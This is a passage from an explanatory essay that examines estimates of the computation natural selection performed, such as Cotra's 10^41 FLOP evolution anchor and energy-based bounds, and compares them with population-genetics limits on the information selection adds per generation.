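# How efficient natural selection is as an optimizer, and what that means for evolution-based estimates of the compute needed for general intelligence

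## The argument from evolution and what it is supposed to bound

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. Biologists and computer scientists often describe it as an optimizer, a process that tries many possibilities and keeps the ones that score better on some measure, here the number of surviving offspring. Over several hundred million years, it turned animals with a few nerve cells into animals that do mathematics. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) treat that history as one very long computation, estimate its size, and argue that engineers should need no more computation than that to build a machine with comparable abilities.

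The unit for these estimates is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication on a computer. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train an AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it does its task well. The estimates range so widely that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

The best-known evolution-based estimate, about 10^41 FLOP, comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI, which is AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. She considered six hypotheses about how much compute the training would take. The most demanding, the evolution anchor, holds that it would take about as much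 computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Cotra's forecast came second in a 2023 survey of what people relied on for their views about when transformative AI will arrive, behind only their own reasoning.

### The argument and its origin

Written out in steps, the argument is short:

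1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. Evolution did so with a finite amount of computation.
3. Human designers can copy evolution's search, or do better.
4. Therefore designers need at most that amount of computation to produce human-level intelligence.

The first premise is uncontroversial. The second is harder to quantify than it sounds, because it requires deciding what counts as computation: only the firing of neurons, or also the chemistry of bodies, the weather and the predators. The third premise joins two rather different claims with an "or". Copying the search requires designers to reproduce everything it depended on, and the copy helps them only if a second run would succeed as the first one did. Doing better requires an algorithm that gets more out of each operation than selection did, and the history of life can't show that designers have one. The conclusion gives only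 an upper bound, so it would still be true if the real requirement were a trillionth of evolution's total.

The argument from evolution is older than the compute estimates based on it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, argued from the 1970s onwards that evolved intelligence should give engineers confidence that intelligent machines are possible, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises, neither of which includes an amount of computation: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably do it too before long.

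Shulman and Bostrom (2012) gave the first careful statement of the argument from evolution in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, where they separated two versions of it that earlier writers had run together. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution as evidence about how hard the problem is. If a blind process found intelligence, workable designs can't be too rare or too well hidden, and engineers will probably find one by whatever method suits them. The argument from evolutionary algorithms starts from genetic algorithms, which programmers already write. These programs repeatedly vary a set of candidate solutions and keep the better ones. On fast enough computers, the argument goes, they could match the cumulative search that natural selection carried out, and so match some of its results, including human-level intelligence.

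Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms needs an estimate of evolution's computation. In the first serious attempt at this upper bound, Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate the world's neurons over a billion years in a one-year run. They concluded that another century of Moore's law (the long-running trend of exponentially cheaper computing) would not make the simulation feasible. They also thought that a sensible engineer could avoid much of nature's waste, but they could not say whether this would save 5 orders of magnitude, 10, or 25. They therefore fell back on the argument from problem difficulty.

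They explain that this retreat requires a reason from outside the evolutionary argument to think that engineers can manage what evolution managed. Readers with enough faith in programmers' ingenuity don't need evolution as evidence, and selection's success won't persuade readers who doubt it. Both arguments also assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard for evolution to reach. Our own existence can't establish this, because any species able to raise the question must have evolved intelligence, however hard that was.

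### Three claims that share the name "upper bound"

People who call evolution's total compute an upper bound may mean any of three claims. The claims need different evidence, so they have separate names here: the replay cost, the soft ceiling and the central estimate.

The *replay cost* is the compute needed to run evolution again on a computer. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, relies on something like it in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" and reasons that even if human brains work in some unique way, a re-run of the whole history of natural selection ought to find that way again. The logic is hard to fault, provided the re-run is complete. It would fail if the compute estimate left out something the original process needed, or if most re-runs ended without anything like a human.

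*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post about Cotra's report, raises the first of those worries. It objects that selection acts on whole organisms in their surroundings, so neurons have no special standing in the process. On that view, a true upper bound has to include the compute needed to simulate the living world down to its molecules, which would be far beyond any count of brain activity. The efficiency of selection, by contrast, does not affect the compute needed to replay evolution, because a faithful copy repeats whatever waste was in the original process.

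The *soft ceiling* is the claim that designers could reach general intelligence without re-running evolution, by spending the same total computation on their own methods, because those methods are no worse than selection at turning computation into ability. Cotra states the evolution anchor in nearly these terms, saying we should expect our algorithms to be "about as efficient as natural selection". She put the chance that 2020 methods would need more computation than even the anchor's wide range allows at roughly 10%, and said that 25% could be defensible too. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays StarCraft. By her count, its training run took less computation than all our ancestors' brains performed in one second. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

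That is decent evidence about particular skills, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, which AlphaStar doesn't have. The soft ceiling would fail if selection had got more from each counted operation than training does. Even a clumsy search could do this if the natural world did much of the work and the count left that work out. Population genetics bears most directly on the soft ceiling, because that claim compares two optimizers.

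Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses "soft upper bound" more loosely in its summary of Cotra's report, to mean a rough latest date for transformative AI. That date is the year in which training a single giant model becomes affordable. Training one is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so a cheaper route may well become available earlier.

The *central estimate* treats evolution's total as the middle of a probability distribution over the training compute that developers will need, not as a bound. Cotra's curve for the evolution anchor has its median at that total and a long tail towards smaller amounts, so about half of the probability lies above the figure that others quote as a maximum. She says one could argue for moving the curve down, since there are fairly straightforward ways to improve on evolution, but gives several reasons for leaving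 it where it is. One is that she might have undercounted evolution's computation, and another is that some machine learning researchers would expect the requirement to exceed evolution's total.

Evidence can suggest that the central estimate is too high or too low. If a developer trained transformative AI with 10^30 FLOP, the central estimate would look much too high, but the result would not contradict the soft ceiling or the estimate of the compute needed to replay evolution.

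The near-certainty applies to a complete replay of evolution, so it is a mistake to attach it to the published figure, which counts only brains and which its author used as a midpoint. Going from an amount of computation to a date also requires assumptions about chip prices and budgets. Karnofsky openly takes this step in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three, partly because Cotra projects that evolution's total will become affordable by then. He also concedes that computing power probably isn't the only obstacle, and two in three is much less confidence than the words "upper bound" suggest.

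### The biology and the information theory

Whether designers can match natural selection depends partly on how much selection happens in a generation. Population geneticists have studied that question for about a century, and their vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small example.

A hypothetical population of 1,000 field mice has 2,000 copies of a gene that affects coat colour, because each mouse inherits one copy from each parent. Some copies make the coat pale and others make it dark. These versions are called *gene variants*. New variants arise by *mutation*, a change in the DNA that usually comes from a copying error. For example, the offspring might have the letter G where the parent had an A, which turns a pale-coat variant into a dark-coat one.

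*Fitness* is the number of surviving offspring that an individual can expect to have. If pale mice average 2.0 and dark mice 2.2, dark mice have a 10% fitness advantage, and the dark variant will tend to spread. *Relative fitness variance* measures how large such differences are across a population. It is the mean squared distance from the average, with each individual's fitness expressed as a multiple of that average. If half the mice can expect one surviving offspring and the other half three, the average is two, the two groups are at 0.5 and 1.5 times the average, and the variance is 0.25. If every mouse could expect two, the variance would be zero and selection would have nothing to act on. The *cost of selection* is the amount of this unequal survival and reproduction needed to change a genome, or to keep new mutations from degrading it.

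Chance also changes how common gene variants are, a process called *genetic drift*. Suppose a population has ten gene copies, five of each variant, and the variants don't affect fitness. If the next generation's ten copies are drawn from these at random, with replacement, there will again be five of each only about a quarter of the time. Starting from an even split, a variant's share typically changes by about 16 percentage points in one generation with ten copies, and by less than 2 with a thousand, so drift is strongest in small populations.

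A population with many members can still be small in this sense. Its *effective population size* is the size of an idealized population that would drift as fast as the real one does. This is usually far smaller than the head count because a few individuals do much of the breeding. For example, a deer herd of 990 females and 10 males drifts as fast as an idealized herd of about 40.

A *substitution* is the replacement of one variant by another throughout the population. The dark variant starts as one copy among the 2,000 and eventually replaces all the others. Most new variants never spread that far. One with no effect on fitness has a one in 2,000 chance of doing so. In the standard textbook model, even a variant that gives its carriers a 10% advantage dies out by chance about four times in five, usually within a few generations of appearing.

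*Recombination* is the shuffling of the parents' genomes in sexual reproduction. Suppose one mouse has a new variant for thicker fur and another has one for sharper hearing. If mice reproduced by cloning, the two family lines would compete, and no mouse could have both benefits until one line happened to develop the other's mutation. Because mice mate, some of their descendants inherit both.

What selection achieves can be measured in *bits*, the unit of information theory. One bit halves the number of possibilities. Finding a coin hidden in one of eight boxes takes three yes-or-no answers, which cut eight boxes to four, then two, then one, so the coin's location is three bits. DNA has four letters, so each position holds two bits, and Cotra takes the human genome to hold about 750 megabytes, or six billion bits.

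That figure is a storage capacity, and selection need not have filled it. *Adaptive information* measures, in bits, how far selection has shifted a population's genomes from what mutation and chance alone would produce. If mutation and chance would leave the four letters equally likely at some position, and selection keeps an A there in every mouse, selection accounts for two bits. If the A is there because of drift, selection accounts for none. FLOP measure the computation used in a search, while bits of adaptive information measure its effect on the genome, so neither number can be used in place of the other.

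### What to check, and in what order

Anyone who meets a figure for evolution's computation can test it in six steps.

1. The count. Which brains does the total include, how many FLOP/s does it assign to each, and over what period? The total is a product, so a factor that is wrong by three orders of magnitude makes the total wrong by three as well.
2. The information gained. How many bits could selection have added in each generation, and how many along the line that led to humans?
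3. The step from information to difficulty. A short answer can be hard to find. A ten-digit lock combination takes only about 33 bits to write down, but a thief who guesses blindly may need ten billion tries. A small number of bits therefore doesn't show, without further argument, that the search was easy or that designers can shorten it.
4. The omitted environment. Animals evolved in a world that supplied their food, enemies and rivals at no computational charge. A simulation would have to pay for some version of it.
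5. Luck. If most planets like Earth never produce intelligence, the total for one successful planet understates what a dependable search would cost, possibly by a very large factor.
6. The weight in a forecast. How much of a forecaster's probability should rest on the corrected figure, and under which of the three claims, now that developers can measure directly what trained models do with far less computation?

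## Counting the computation done by evolution

No one knows how many animals have lived or how much computation their nervous systems did, so every estimate of evolution's total computation is a product of rough guesses. Forecasters have based estimates on all the world's brains or on the sunlight Earth receives, and one could also count only our ancestors, a much smaller number of animals. The totals range from about 10^33 to 10^51 FLOP, mostly because they count different things, and better biological data would narrow the range only a little.

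### Cotra's brain count

Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that all the animals alive at a typical moment perform each second.

She counts the time since nervous systems appeared. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she assumes this happened around when animals split from the rest of complex life. TimeTree, an online database of such splits, gives a date of about 600 million years ago, or 2×10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. A few lines later she refers to about a billion years instead, but the difference is less than a factor of two and hardly matters here.

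To estimate the computation per second, Cotra took animal population figures from a blog post about wild-animal numbers. The animals that matter most in the estimate are nematodes, a phylum of small worms. Estimates of how many are alive run from 10^20 to 10^22, and Cotra uses 10^21. She credits each worm with 10^4 FLOP/s. The laboratory species *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, so this is slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. Her human figure, 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, implies a roughly similar rate of one to ten. Together, the world's nematodes perform about 10^25 FLOP every second.

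Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s perform 7×10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes. Cotra bases her total on the nematodes because the human population became this large only recently, while tiny animals have probably always been about as common as they are now. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at fewer than 10^7, which would have added at most a thousandth of the nematodes' computation. Cotra concludes that our "average ancestor" was tiny, performed about as many FLOP/s as a nematode, and belonged to a population of about 10^21. Her total is therefore 10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP.

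Cotra calls the evolution anchor "the one I have spent the least time thinking about", expects that more research could easily improve its inputs, and gave it a weight of only 10% in her forecast. She worries that it may undercount computation because some cells did the work of neurons before true neurons existed, and because simulating the DNA of ancestors with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She didn't correct for either, and describes leaving the curve where it was as "an easy fudge" to make up for them.

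She then turned one number into a probability distribution. She first allowed for uncertainty about the length of the period, the size of the population, the worms' FLOP/s, and how well machine learning architectures compare with brains. She multiplied the result by a second distribution, centred on one, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a skew towards lower values. A requirement of 10^36 FLOP is therefore only about one standard deviation below the centre.

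Uncertainty about the number of nematodes explains little of that width, since it moves the total by only about one order of magnitude either way. Cotra used the same five orders of magnitude for her lifetime anchor, the hypothesis that training will take about as much computation as one human brain performs while growing up, roughly 10^24 FLOP. There she explains that she based the width on her beliefs about algorithmic progress. So the spread mostly reflects uncertainty about how developers' methods compare with evolution's, and even an exact count of every animal that ever lived would barely narrow it.

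### Neurons instead of worms, and the range in *Superintelligence*

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar count eight years earlier, starting from insects. They assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly. This is deliberately generous, because most of the smaller species may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied the resulting 10^24 neurons by ten to account for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans).

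Shulman and Bostrom then had to estimate the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second. Very simple models take about 1,000 FLOP. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and models that divide each neuron into many compartments take three or four orders of magnitude more than that. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units could reduce the 1,000 FLOP figure by two or three orders of magnitude. They concluded that a computer would need to perform 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year.

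Those figures are speeds, in FLOP/s. A computer running at those speeds for a year, about 3×10^7 seconds, would perform between 3×10^38 and 3×10^51 FLOP in total. The low figure also appears to be a mistake. If each of the 10^25 neurons takes 1 FLOP/s to simulate in real time and the simulation runs a billion times faster than that, the required speed is 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the stated figure. This correction raises the lowest total to about 3×10^41 FLOP.

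The same numbers appear in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where they are easy to mistake for a total number of operations. In a passage that a reader copied to Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, Bostrom writes that 10^31 to 10^44 operations may be enough to simulate everything that neurons have done in the history of life. *Superintelligence reading group 3 AI and uploads*, a discussion guide to the book, gives his estimate as 10^30 to 10^40 FLOPS-years, meaning a speed sustained for a year. The derivation in the 2012 paper shows that the range is a speed. Quoting it as a total understates the total by a factor of about 30 million, the number of seconds in a year.

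The mistake makes Cotra's figure of 10^41 look cautious, because it would be near the top of the range if 10^31 to 10^44 were a total. It is actually near the bottom of the real totals, or just below them once the slip is corrected. Part of the difference comes from Shulman and Bostrom's larger number of neurons, but most of it comes from the detailed neuron models at the top of their range. Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s for a *C. elegans* worm, which has 302 neurons, is about 30 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, 10^25 neurons would perform about 3×10^42 FLOP over 10^16 seconds, only 30 times her total.

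### Erdil's energy count

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated evolution's computation without counting any animals. He used Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy a computing step can use. Erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. The energy that reaches the Earth therefore limits how many bits can have been erased on the planet.

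Ahuja and Schmidt set out his steps. The Earth has an energy budget of about 4×10^24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes at least 3×10^-23 joules, so a year's energy would pay for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then reduces this figure for four reasons:

- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which makes each erasure a hundred times more expensive (2 orders of magnitude).
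- One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures (2 to 3 orders).
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires (4 to 5 orders).
- Most of the energy does nothing for evolution (2 to 3 orders).

The reductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil's figure is 10^36 a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a question he posted on the forum LessWrong, he treats 10^45 as a bound that "seems sufficiently big to be safe". Physics alone, with only the correction for temperature, gives a limit of about 10^54 bit erasures over a billion years. The further reduction to 10^45 is Erdil's judgement.

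The figure of 10^45 also appears as the brain count, for example in the blogger Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on the biological anchors report, but Cotra's own figure for that count is 10^41.

Part of Erdil's judgement can be checked against the human brain, which uses about 20 watts. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses 2×10^-14 joules per FLOP, around seven million times the Landauer limit at body temperature. Erdil's allowances for erasures per FLOP and for physical inefficiency multiply to between one million and a hundred million, so the brain falls inside his range. A commenter on his post objects that he compares unlike things, because a FLOP is made of many simple operations and much of the energy in any real computer goes into its wiring. That is a fair complaint about how he divides the reduction between the two allowances, but it matters less for their product.

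### The revision by Ahuja and Schmidt

Ahuja and Schmidt thought that the Landauer limit made evolution look far too efficient, so they used the efficiency of people instead. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by the energy a human brain uses per FLOP. A second version uses the whole body's energy per FLOP of brain activity. Most sunlight warms air, rock and water without processing information, so they reason that the average joule reaching the Earth must produce fewer FLOP than the average joule a person uses. The results, 6×10^40 FLOP for the brain and 2×10^40 for the body, should therefore be upper bounds. The second is lower because the body uses several times as much energy for the same brain activity. Their best guesses are far lower, at about 9×10^37 and 2×10^37.

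Both upper bounds are within a factor of ten of Cotra's 10^41, but the arithmetic doesn't support treating this as confirmation from an independent method. A billion years of the Earth's energy budget is 4×10^33 joules, enough for 2×10^47 FLOP at the brain's efficiency of 2×10^-14 joules per FLOP. That is more than three million times their figure for the brain, 6×10^40 FLOP, which would use only about 300 years of sunlight. Their inputs must include a further reduction of more than six orders of magnitude, which their write-up doesn't explain.

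The reduction might be defensible as a guess about the share of sunlight that ends up powering nervous systems. At the brain's efficiency, Cotra's total would need about one two-millionth of the energy budget, so a tiny share is plausible. But a guess can't produce an upper bound unless someone shows that the true share is no larger. Replacing the unexplained reduction with Erdil's allowance for energy that does nothing for evolution gives between 2×10^44 and 2×10^45 FLOP at the brain's efficiency. That is about what Erdil found, so on this evidence Ahuja and Schmidt's figures don't tighten Erdil's bound. They also posted the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked.

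### Whether energy measures computation

The Landauer limit gives the maximum number of bits that a given amount of energy could erase, not the number it did erase. A rock in the sun absorbs energy all day and releases it at night, but this involves no search. To estimate evolution's computation from sunlight, a researcher has to decide what fraction of the energy went into processing information, which is most of what the estimate was meant to determine.

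The firing of neurons seems to count as information processing, but Ahuja and Schmidt can't say whether the decay of dead matter, the extinction of a species or the loss of a gene from a population should count too. They take the energy method to capture all neural activity plus a significant surplus, and call the conversion to FLOP "very weird".

Their revision makes the problem worse in one respect. Erdil's starting point covers any process that erases information, in a brain or a bacterium, which is the method's main attraction. The revision relies instead on the energy a human brain uses per FLOP, which describes only brains. Cells copy DNA and build proteins with far less energy per elementary step, and the commenter on Erdil's post even puts evolved molecular machines right at the Landauer limit. If that chemistry counts as computation, a bound based on brain efficiency could be much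 too low. If it doesn't, there is little reason to start from the energy of the whole planet instead of counting neurons.

Energy can still rule out a brain count that needs more power than the biosphere has. Cotra's is well within that limit. Her 10^25 FLOP/s would take about 200 billion watts at the brain's efficiency, while photosynthesis captures on the order of 100 trillion. But the energy count doesn't help in choosing between 10^41 and 10^44. It also doesn't show how much energy a simulation of those natural processes would take, because simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself.

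### Counting only our own ancestors

The nematodes that account for most of the computation in Cotra's estimate were not our ancestors, which is a bigger problem than any of her inputs. Their lineage split from ours more than 500 million years ago, and selection among worms has not changed a human gene since. Cotra starts from the computation that all nematodes perform today, assumes that tiny animals were always about this numerous, and concludes that "our ancestors" performed 10^25 FLOP per second. This treats a phylum of many thousands of species as a single ancestral population.

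A rough recount, covering only our own lineage since it separated from that of chimpanzees, illustrates how much this matters. It uses round numbers and assumes that the split happened 2.4×10^14 seconds (about 7.5 million years) ago. It also assumes a population of 10^4, the customary round figure for the effective population size of our ancestors, with each brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s. The product is about 2×10^33 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of Cotra's total.

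The figure of 10^4 is an effective population size, and the actual population was certainly larger. With 10^7 individuals, Shulman and Bostrom's upper limit for humans before farming, the total rises to about 2×10^36. An estimate of the computation that evolution did should include every brain, but a designer who wanted a population with the same amount of drift would need only 10^4 simulated individuals, provided they bred as evenly as the idealized population in the definition of effective size.

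The brain figure is uncertain too. In a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Joe Carlsmith estimated that reproducing the brain's mechanisms would take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Using either end of that range instead of 10^15 would change the recount by two orders of magnitude. A constant 10^15 also overstates the computation done by the earliest of these ancestors, whose brains were about a third the size of ours, but that error is small by comparison.

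The recount's most serious omission is the computation evolution did before our ancestors split from chimpanzees. By then they already had an ape's brain, with vision, memory, social skills and considerable ability to learn. Counting from the first neurons requires guesses about species that left few traces. If the ancestral species averaged a billion fish-like animals at 10^10 FLOP/s each over 600 million years, they performed about 2×10^35 FLOP. A quadrillion worm-sized ancestors at 10^4 FLOP/s each would give the same total. Both populations are hypothetical, and the real one could at times have been a thousand times larger, but the total would still be well below 10^41 FLOP. To reach Cotra's figure, our ancestors would have had to perform as much computation per second as all the nematodes now alive, from the first neurons to the present.

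One reason to count the worms anyway is that someone re-running evolution would not know beforehand which lineage would produce intelligence, and so would have to simulate the others as well. Some of those others were also food, parasites or competitors for our ancestors, so a simulation might have to include them as part of the environment. A count of all animal brains is therefore a better basis than a count of our ancestors for estimating the compute needed to re-run evolution, and 10^41 may even be too low.

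Including the worms makes the central estimate, which assumes algorithms about as efficient as natural selection, harder to defend. If most of the computation took place in lineages that contributed nothing to the human brain, selection was far more efficient along our own line than 10^41 suggests, and equally efficient algorithms would need much less computation. Cotra comes close to this point in observing that population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can support, and were probably far too large for an efficient search. The figure for our lineage alone would be a poor upper bound, though, because it covers only a line that is known to have succeeded, and its short version starts with a brain that developers would have to build.

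### Which choices move the total most

The table compares the range of each choice with its effect on the total. Each row applies only to the counts that use that input.

| Choice | Low value | High value | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 600 million years | 1 billion years | Less than a factor of 2 |
| Nematodes alive at one time | 10^20 | 10^22 | 2 orders of magnitude |
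| Human ancestors alive at one time | 10^4 | 10^7 | 3 orders |
| FLOP/s of a human brain | 10^13 | 10^17 | 4 orders |
| Share of the Earth's energy that counts | 3×10^-7 | 10^-2 | 4 to 5 orders |
| Whose brains count | Our line since the chimpanzee split | All animals since the first neurons | About 8 orders |
| FLOP/s to simulate one neuron | 1 | 10^10 | 10 orders |

The two largest effects on the estimate come from choices that fossil evidence could not settle, while factual questions about the past, such as the age of neurons and the number of worms, have the smallest effects.

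How much detail a simulated neuron needs depends on what it has to do. The most detailed models track voltages in many parts of each cell. An exact replay of evolution might need some of that detail if evolution made use of it, though nobody knows whether it did. AI developers don't need to reproduce it, because the artificial neurons in today's models are simple sums that leave out nearly all of the cell's biology. Forecasters who use evolution's total to estimate training compute therefore have good reason to prefer the low end of the range. For estimating the compute needed for a faithful replay, a total of 10^45 or 10^50 is no less reasonable than 10^41.

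## The case that selection gains about one bit per generation

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP measures activity in nervous systems, and most of that activity had no lasting effect on any genome. Estimates of how much selection changes a genome start instead from the number of deaths. One variant can replace another only if organisms without it leave fewer offspring, and a species can lose only so many offspring before it dies out. Several authors have concluded from this that selection gains about one bit per generation for a whole species, not for each animal.

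### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957, J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, calculated the number of deaths. His paper, "The Cost of Natural Selection", is reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990).

The simplest case is an organism with a single copy of each gene, such as a bacterium. A fraction p of the population carries a favourable variant, and a non-carrier is only 1 − s times as likely as a carrier to survive and reproduce. Non-carriers make up 1 − p of the population, so a fraction s(1 − p) of each generation dies for want of the variant. Geneticists call this fraction the load. Haldane added up the load over all the generations that the variant takes to spread:

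1. When selection is weak, the variant's share grows by about s × p × (1 − p) per generation.
2. Growing by a small amount dp therefore takes dp / [s × p × (1 − p)] generations.
3. Multiplying that time by the load, s(1 − p), leaves dp / p.
4. Summing dp / p from the starting share p₀ up to 1 gives −ln p₀.

The total number of deaths from selection is a multiple of the population size and doesn't depend on the strength of selection, s, because stronger selection kills more organisms in each generation but takes fewer generations.

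Suppose that 100 bacteria in a population of a million carry the variant, so p₀ is one in 10,000 and −ln p₀ is 9.2. If non-carriers are 1% less likely to survive, selection kills about 10,000 bacteria in the first generation and takes about 1,800 generations to make the variant nearly universal. At a 10% disadvantage, it kills 100,000 in the first generation and takes only about 175 generations. Total deaths are similar in the two cases, at 9.2 million and 8.8 million. The starting share doesn't matter much either. Total deaths are 4.6 times the population for a variant that starts at 1%, and 13.8 times for one that starts at one in a million.

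Animals carry two copies of each gene, which usually raises the cost because a death can remove a favoured copy along with an unfavoured one. If the variant affects only animals with two copies of it, selection can hardly act while it is rare, and the cost can reach about 100. Haldane took 30 as a representative value and supposed that selection typically removes about 10% of a generation, so a species needs 30 / 0.1 = 300 generations for each substitution. This is the average spacing between substitutions, and many can be under way at once.

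Haldane derived the 30, but he chose the 10% by judgement, with few measurements to go on. In one London district, 95.5% of all babies survived birth and their first month, against 98.5% of those of the most favourable weight, a selective loss of about 3%. His example at the other extreme was the peppered moth, which evolved dark wings in sooty industrial areas. He thought selection about that strong would halve a species' reproductive capacity and allow a substitution every 43 generations, but he doubted that it had often been so intense. As a check, he supposed that two related species differ at 1,000 genes, which would take 300,000 generations, and compared this with a fossil-based estimate of 500,000 years for a new mammal species. The comparison is weak support because nobody then knew how many genes separate two species. Haldane expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision".

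### From deaths to bits

Motoo Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, expressed Haldane's cost in terms of information. He measured the information in an outcome by how improbable it would have been by chance. A variant with no effect on fitness has a probability p₀ of taking over the population through drift, equal to its starting frequency. If selection makes the takeover certain, it contributes log2(1/p₀) bits. For a variant that starts at a frequency of one in 10,000, that is 13.3 bits.

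Haldane's −ln p₀ is the same logarithm in a different base. Information theorists call it the surprisal of an event with probability p₀, and Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a recent derivation of Haldane's result, expresses the cost as surprisal. The gain in bits per generation is therefore the load per generation divided by ln 2 (about 0.69). Kimura used a load of 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that evolution at this rate had accumulated about 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian. That implies roughly 350 million generations of about a year and a half each, a generation time more typical of small animals than of apes.

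Neither number was measured, and the load of 0.199 comes from Kimura's hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates and dominance (how strongly a variant acts in a single copy) to minimize the total load. With Haldane's numbers, one substitution worth about 14 bits every 300 generations, the rate would be only about 0.05 bits per generation.

Adding up the bits can also overstate how much information lasts. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure adaptive information, and by that measure fixing one DNA letter gains two bits in the long run. Kimura's 13.3 bits correctly compare the result with what drift would probably have done from the same starting point. But over a long enough time, mutation would have scrambled the letter anyway, so only two bits remain. If each of Kimura's substitutions changed a single letter and started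 at a frequency of one in 10,000, his 10^8 bits would represent 7.5 million substitutions and at most 15 million bits of lasting information.

### Worden's limit on visible traits

Robert Worden derived another limit in 1995. It applies to what he calls genetic information in the phenotype (an organism's observable traits), though people often quote it as a limit on genomes. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022), a postscript to the original paper, illustrates the quantity with eye colour. A population gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed. It also gains one bit when its weights narrow from 50 ± 10 kg to 50 ± 5 kg.

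If each couple has N offspring on average, Worden's limit on the long-run gain is about log2(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. The limit covers all traits under selection combined, so the limit for any one part of the body, such as the brain, is typically a small fraction of a bit. The "fraction of a bit" in summaries of his work is this limit for a single part, while his limit for the whole organism is a few bits.

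Worden's measure has the advantage of counting what selection can act on, so changes to a genome add nothing unless they alter a trait. Taken literally, though, it misses some obvious adaptation. If thousands of generations of selection raised a population's average weight from 50 to 60 kg but left the spread the same, adaptive information would register the change and Worden's measure would not.

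The limit also has exceptions in the short run. If moles lost their eyes through a single genetic switch but kept the genes for building eyes, their descendants could regain them within a few generations, far faster than the limit allows. Worden intended the limit to hold for both sexual species and clones, but he accepts that his mathematics is not a rigorous proof.

### Yudkowsky's limit on the size of a genome

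The best-known version among people interested in AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), a blog post that goes from how fast selection adds information to how much a genome can hold. Like Worden, he starts from the number of offspring. He puts mammals at roughly one bit per generation, equivalent to losing half the offspring, and stresses that this bit is divided among all the variants in the population.

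Selection must also remove harmful mutations. Yudkowsky uses a rule that geneticists summarise as "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills its carrier at once causes one death. A mutation that kills only one in 10,000 carriers spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death. Either way, the population loses about one member for each new harmful mutation, so preserving a trivial gene takes as much selection as preserving a vital one.

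The bound then follows from the mutation rate, which Yudkowsky takes to be 10^-8 per DNA letter per generation. A genome with 10^8 letters that matter acquires about one harmful mutation each time it is copied, which is about as many as one bit of selection can remove. If more letters mattered, harmful mutations would accumulate faster than deaths removed them. At two bits per letter, 10^8 letters hold 25 megabytes, a thirtieth of the genome's storage capacity.

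The rule is sound if harmful mutations act independently, so that their effects on survival multiply. If each offspring carries an average of U new harmful mutations, the fraction of offspring that survive selection in a stable population is about e^−U. A population that loses half its offspring to selection can therefore sustain a U of about 0.7, which is close enough to Yudkowsky's round figure of one.

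Yudkowsky tested the argument with a simulation in which each pair of parents had four children and the fitter half of the children survived. The argument failed because the population preserved more information than the bound allowed. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information a population could maintain scaled as the inverse square of the mutation rate rather than the inverse. If that held generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful.

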